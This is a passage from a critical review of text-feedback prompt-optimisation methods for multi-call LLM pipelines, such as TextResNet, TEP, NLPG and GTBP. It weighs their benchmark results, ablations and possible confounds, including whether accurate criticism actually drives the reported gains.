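| TextGrad with summaries | 24.1 ± 1.3 | 35.1 ± 0.7 | 56.1 ± 1.9 | 40.7 ± 1.2 |
| TextResNet | 46.2 ± 1.2 | 37.9 ± 0.5 | 60.3 ± 1.5 | 41.8 ± 0.9 |
| TEP | 48.7 ± 1.3 | 39.0 ± 0.4 | 62.0 ± 1.3 | 42.7 ± 0.7 |

TextResNet, with a budget of 100 optimisation steps of eight questions each, beat every method that Huang and colleagues compared it with, but its lead over the best of them was small. The lead was 1.3 points on HotpotQA, or about one of the 100 test questions, and 2.2 points on BigCodeBench, or about one and a half of the 70 test tasks. On PubMedQA and STaRK-Prime it was under half a point. The ± margins may also be too narrow. The settings list three test repeats but only one random seed, so the margins probably don't include the variation from running the optimiser again.

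On HotpotQA, DSPy came closest to TextResNet, gaining 11.0 points over the unoptimised pipeline compared with TextResNet's 12.3. DSPy is a library whose optimiser proposes instructions for the calls and searches for the combination that gives the best final answers, without sending criticism back through the chain. It achieved this gain even though Huang and colleagues had switched off its usual ability to add worked examples to the prompts.

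### A baseline that made things worse

TextResNet beat TextGrad by 21 points on HotpotQA, but almost half of that lead exists because TextGrad scored 9 points below the pipeline with no optimisation.

It is unclear why TextGrad did so badly. TextGrad kept whichever prompt scored best on a separate set of questions, which should have filtered out most harmful rewrites. The optimisers may have started from weaker prompts than the unoptimised pipeline, which told some calls to reason step by step. If TextGrad's starting prompts lacked that instruction, its score of 24.9 could even be an improvement.

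TextGrad can improve results on HotpotQA. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *NLPG*, list results for a different HotpotQA program, which searches twice and runs on GPT-4.1 Mini, where TextGrad raised the share of exactly correct answers from 38.0% to 62.3%. This doesn't conflict with the TextResNet result, because the model, program and scoring all differ. But the contrast makes it risky to treat the 24.9 in the TextResNet tests as the normal effect of unfiltered feedback.

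### What each part of TextResNet adds

To find out which parts mattered, Huang and colleagues began with TextGrad and added the parts of TextResNet one at a time.

| Version | HotpotQA | Gain | BigCodeBench | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 24.9 | | 35.7 | |
| Add the shared record of outputs | 32.2 | 7.3 | 36.1 | 0.4 |
| Split feedback into local and upstream parts | 36.7 | 4.5 | 36.5 | 0.4 |
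| Add routing, with stop-gradients | 37.7 | 1.0 | 36.7 | 0.2 |
| Add scheduling | 46.2 | 8.5 | 37.9 | 1.2 |

Routing contributed the least on both benchmarks. On HotpotQA it added 1.0 of the 21.4 points, or about 5%, which is less than the margin on the final score. On BigCodeBench it added a seventh of one task. The two largest gains on HotpotQA came from parts that Proposition 4.2 does not cover: the shared record, which carries outputs forward, and scheduling, which determines which prompt to rewrite next.

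The stop-gradient may account for more than the gain from the routing step. Splitting the criticism may already keep some of the advice meant for the current call out of the upstream message, though the ablation doesn't show how much. Splitting and routing together added 5.6 points, about a quarter of the total. If the order in which the parts were added makes no difference, that is a reasonable upper estimate for the effect of everything that resembles a filter on feedback.

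The order probably matters, because scheduling depends on routing. The scheduler counts the LOCAL messages that each call has collected since its last rewrite and picks a call with probability proportional to exp(count/τ), where a smaller τ favours high counts more strongly. Suppose τ is 2 and the four calls have 6, 4, 1 and 1 messages. The scheduler then has a 65% chance of picking the first call and a 24% chance of picking the second. If misdirected criticism raised the counts to 6, 6, 5 and 5, the probabilities would be 31%, 31%, 19% and 19%, not far from an equal chance for each call.

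In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues plotted the training progress of a version that kept scheduling but had no routing. It improved more slowly than the full method and settled at a lower score. So routing seems to add more than the 1.0 points shown in the table when it is combined with scheduling, though the researchers give no exact final score for the version without routing.

They attribute the slower progress to accumulating noise, but poor counts in the scheduler's tally would produce the same curve. If a stop-gradient helps mainly by keeping stray messages out of that tally, it would help at any depth, even in a chain of two calls, and limiting noise over many hops would not explain the benefit. Comparing routed and unrouted versions in long chains, both with a round-robin scheduler, would separate the two explanations. They did test round-robin and random scheduling in the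 full method, and both did worse than scheduling by counts.

TextResNet still scored well above TextGrad with the weaker Llama-3-8B as its sorting model. A weaker model should block less noise and more signal, so this suggests that accurate blocking is not essential. But this is a weak test because TextGrad scored so low.

Stops appear to save tokens. The amount of feedback fell during training, partly because more of it ended in a stop, and over 100 steps TextResNet used about 21,000 tokens while TextGrad used about 63,000. Those totals are oddly small, since 21,000 tokens over 800 questions is about 26 per question. They may be averages of some kind, in which case the threefold saving could still be right.

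### Stretching the HotpotQA chain to 20 calls

The main benchmarks use short pipelines, so they are a poor test of claims about depth. Huang and colleagues therefore lengthened the five-part HotpotQA pipeline to 10, 15 and 20 parts by adding calls meant only to restate their input without loss. TextGrad's score fell rapidly as the chain grew, and TextGrad with summaries did worst in the long chains. TextResNet's score stayed high even at 20 parts.

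A bound on noise would produce this pattern, but the padding makes it hard to attribute the pattern to such a bound. A call that copies its input perfectly is never at fault, so a sorting model that works correctly would always pass the criticism on and never issue a stop-gradient there. If each hop added the same amount of noise, σ², feedback that crossed 15 padded calls would gain 15σ² with no stop to remove it. The noise would level off only if the sorting model cleaned each message as it passed it on, which it isn't instructed to do.

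Errors in the forward pass could also explain the result. If a restating call drops a detail, later calls in the TextGrad chain have no other source for it, while TextResNet's calls may still be able to read the original entry in the shared record. The limited number of optimisation steps is another possible explanation. If the longer chains also had 100 steps, an even division would give each prompt about 25 rewrites in the original pipeline and only about 5 in the longest, where most of the rewrites would go to calls that had little to improve. A scheduler that follows the counts can avoid wasting steps on those calls.

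An ablation at 20 calls would show which of these matters, but the test compared only the complete TextResNet with the two versions of TextGrad.

Huang and colleagues call the experiment a stress test for long feedback paths, but they caution that depth is not the only driver of the gains. They think it also matters how strongly the calls depend on one another. TextResNet led TextGrad by 21.4 points on HotpotQA, where the calls form a tight sequence, and by 0.4 points on STaRK-Prime, where the two scoring calls work side by side. Their explanation is plausible, but most of the contrast comes from TextGrad's unusually low score on HotpotQA. Compared with the unoptimised pipelines, TextResNet gained 12.3 points on HotpotQA and between 2.0 and 3.7 on the other benchmarks.

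### Local critics in place of a feedback chain

TEP avoids accumulating noise by not passing criticism from call to call. In its local phase, critics rate each output from 1 to 5 on six general qualities and on task-specific criteria. Refinement stops early if three scores in a row are close together or if the suggestions become purely stylistic.

In the task-level phase, a critic compares each call's outputs before and after a small edit, or nudge, to its prompt. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a function returned one result when someone asked for zero. After a nudge towards stricter handling of such edge cases, the critic identified replacing ≥ with > in a loop condition as the useful change. A final call combines the feedback from both phases into a new prompt. The nudges shrink by 10% each round.

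No message in this design has to stay intact across many steps. But the system still has to turn a wrong final answer into a criterion for a component such as the hint generator, and Chen and colleagues describe that step only in general terms. It requires working out which component caused the error, as TextResNet's sorting model also must. TEP's score collapsed in an ablation that removed the task-level phase, which suggests that a lot depends on solving this problem.

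TEP scored between 1.0 and 2.5 points higher than TextResNet on all four benchmarks. That is too little to rank them, since the difference on BigCodeBench is less than one task and the two methods never ran side by side. For PubMedQA, Chen and colleagues name GPT-4o as the base model, while TextResNet used the smaller GPT-4o-mini by default. Yet the two papers report identical scores, to the second decimal, for the unoptimised pipeline, DSPy and TextGrad, including on PubMedQA. The papers share two authors, so they probably used the same baseline runs. If TEP ran on a stronger model than the baselines did, part of its PubMedQA gain came from the model.

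Results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, suggest that TEP's advantage over TextGrad does not depend only on pipeline depth. TEP improved answers there with a single call and scored 44.5%, compared with 41.0% for TextGrad and 38.5% with no optimisation. The lead over TextGrad is small, at seven of 200 questions, but it cannot come from avoiding hops because there was no chain.

*Optimas*, which supplied the pipelines, is also a local method. It trains a separate reward model for each part of a system so that a higher local reward tends to mean a better final result. Huang and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because of this extra training. They ran it separately and stopped after about $20, the cost of a TextResNet run, when its validation F1 on HotpotQA was about 27.

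Optimas normally runs for more than five times that long. They also report that Optimas gained about 2.0 points over TextGrad for every $10 spent. If that figure is for full runs of six to eight hours at $16 an hour, Optimas's final score would be between 44 and 50, about the same as TextResNet's. In that case, routing would be several times cheaper but no more accurate.

### Requiring evidence before a correction counts

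NLPG, which appeared in September 2026, still sends criticism backward but adds two checks. It leaves the pipeline's original prompts alone and gives each call, or each type of task, a small memory of general instructions. At most three or four of these instructions go into the prompt at a time.

After a failed run, NLPG's critic starts at the final call and works back through the calls that fed into it. At each one it can write a correction or send more specific feedback to an earlier call, but it is supposed to stop if the evidence does not justify blaming anything further upstream. TextResNet instead stops when it decides that the fault is local, so a confident mistake about the fault's location can send feedback further upstream. NLPG's rule could block plausible but unsupported criticism, the kind most likely to get past a sorting model, though it could also block correct advice that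 is hard to prove from the record.

The second check applies across runs. Liu and colleagues rank each correction by

score = (share of relevant runs that support it) × (failure weight) × (critic's confidence)

where the failure weight is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Suppose a call has 60 relevant runs. A correction that arises in six of them, with a confidence of 0.9, scores 0.09. One that arises in a single run with the same confidence scores 0.015. A new set of instructions then replaces the old one only if it does better on separate validation questions.

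This should remove many random errors, because they are unlikely to recur. It would not remove a misunderstanding that the critic repeats in every run, because the repetition would look like strong support. The grouping also relies on the wording of the corrections, so the same advice phrased differently might count as several weak corrections.

On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, NLPG got 72.7% of answers exactly right, compared with 62.3% for TextGrad and 69.0% for GEPA, which rewrites prompts after a model has read records of whole runs. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, NLPG got 73.7%, compared with 42.3% for the unoptimised program.

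The ablations used 150 examples from IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions about the form of an answer. Scores fell by 5.3 points without textual gradients, 4.0 without policy updates, and 3.3 without the credit that assigns a correction to a particular route. In IFBench, a route is a type of instruction, such as one about word counts, and all the corrections go into the prompt that generates the response. The 3.3-point drop therefore supports grouping corrections by instruction type, but it doesn't test feedback that crosses several calls. None of the ablations removed the stopping rule.

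Liu and colleagues also found that about 78% of the diagnoses they audited were based on a requirement that the response had failed to meet. Yet Qwen3-8B repaired only eight of 91 failed responses when it used the diagnoses. Most of the failures came after the diagnosis, because the model often could not carry out the advice, and improving how feedback is delivered would not fix that.

### Sending back targets instead of criticism

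Graph-based Target Back-Propagation (GTBP), from June 2026, replaces criticism with examples of what each call should have produced. Zhu and colleagues use the correct answer as the target for the final call. A model then works out the smallest change to that call's input that would have led it to the target. The revised input supplies targets for the earlier calls, and another model call edits each prompt to bring the actual outputs closer to their targets.

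For the Chevrolet question, the target answer would be the Big Block, and the target hints would probably be the old hints with the engine's name corrected. These targets are more specific than feedback such as "improve retrieval". But if the retrieved passages never mentioned the Big Block, the hint generator could match its target only by inventing the fact. A method that sends targets back still needs a way to tell whether a call had the information to meet them.

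The experiments used GPT-4.1-mini and workflows in which one, two or four calls work in parallel and pass their results to a final call.

| Test | One plain prompt | GEPA | GTBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, with the passages supplied (F1) | 75.4 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (accuracy) | 61.1% | 64.1% | 66.9% |
| SubPOP, predicting survey answers (error, lower is better) | 0.126 | 0.116 | 0.107 |

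GTBP came first on all three, but it also used more calls to answer each question than a single plain prompt, which can raise accuracy by itself. Zhu and colleagues describe its training cost as comparable to or lower than GEPA's. That is true for LiveBench-Math and SubPOP, but on HotpotQA, by their own counts, GTBP used about eight times as many tokens as GEPA.

These workflows have only one hop, so they do not test how well GTBP works in deeper pipelines. In a deeper graph, a call that feeds several others could receive conflicting targets, and GTBP would need a new rule to handle them. Zhu and colleagues leave both questions open, and they did not compare GTBP with TextGrad or TextResNet.

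### Is the feedback doing the work?

All of these methods assume that better feedback leads to better prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompt optimisation helps at all by running six methods on four tasks, three times each, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored below the unoptimised one.

Results differed sharply between tasks, which the average does not show. On HelpSteer2, where the model grades answers, all six methods beat the plain prompt on average, by up to 6.8 points. The winning prompts asked for a structured rubric and a fixed output format, which the model could produce but did not use by default. If all 18 runs on this task were improvements, about 65% of the runs on the other three tasks made results worse.

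TextGrad was not among the six methods, each task involved a single call, and the optimisers had only 20 training questions. The study therefore provides little evidence about routing, though it does make TextGrad's loss on HotpotQA less surprising. Zhang and colleagues recommend trying 10 to 20 candidate prompts first and optimising further only if the best one gains more than 2 points.

In a separate experiment on chains of two calls, they wrote ten prompts for each call and tried all 100 combinations on 30 questions per task. The best prompt for one call hardly depended on the prompt used for the other. On HotpotQA with Claude Haiku 4.5, this dependence accounted for 0.18% of the variation in scores. They conclude that developers can optimise each prompt separately, at least in systems like these.

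That would favour local methods, but the test was unlikely to find a strong dependence because the choice of prompt made little difference at either call. On the same task, the choice for the first call explained 0.05% of the variation and the choice for the second explained 0.37%. Even if two prompts do not interact, a developer still has to know which of them caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues expect that chains of three or more calls could behave differently.

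*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026; not the Chen of the TEP paper) tested prompt search without the feedback. Chen showed a model a few random training examples, asked it for new prompts, scored them and kept the best. In a comparison using GPT-4.1-mini and a single random seed, this matched GEPA's average over six benchmarks with 55% fewer runs and calls. GEPA kept a 6-point lead on HotpotQA, so reading the records of runs may help more when calls build on one another. On HoVer, which also requires several searches, the simpler method did well, but only with a much larger budget.

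Criticism of the gradient analogy raises a similar doubt. Besides training on wrong answers, Melcer and colleagues compared the usual sequence of criticism steps with a single call that received the question, the model's answer and the correct answer and rewrote the prompt directly. The sequence did better on the logic puzzles when the optimiser accepted every rewrite, but they found no significant difference on the science questions or the arithmetic. Accuracy on those two tasks also rose when they asked a model to improve the prompt without giving it any data.

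TextResNet's rewriting call also gets a lot of general advice, such as to put the most important rules last, write them in capitals and make the new prompt stricter than the old one, regardless of the feedback. Some of the gain on HotpotQA could come from this advice. Running TextResNet with the same rewriting instructions and schedule, but with feedback from unrelated questions, would show how much of the improvement depends on accurate criticism.

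### The quantities in the bound

None of these studies measured the noise per hop (σ²), the stop probability (p) or the signal-to-noise ratio. In Huang and colleagues' paper, σ² and p appear only in the derivation. The closest measurement is the share of feedback that the sorting model classed as local or upstream during training. That share doesn't give p, the chance that the model blocks a piece of noise, because nobody recorded which of the blocked messages were noise.

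The models are also old. The TextResNet and TEP results come mainly from GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o, all from 2024, and the newer methods used GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-8B, from 2025. A stronger model would probably lose less when it rewrites criticism, which would lower σ² and leave less for routing to fix. It might also need less optimisation. Zhang and colleagues argue that newer models already do by default much of what optimisers used to discover. Most of the methods that helped Claude Haiku 4.5 on HelpSteer2 did not help Amazon's Nova Lite, the other model they tried.
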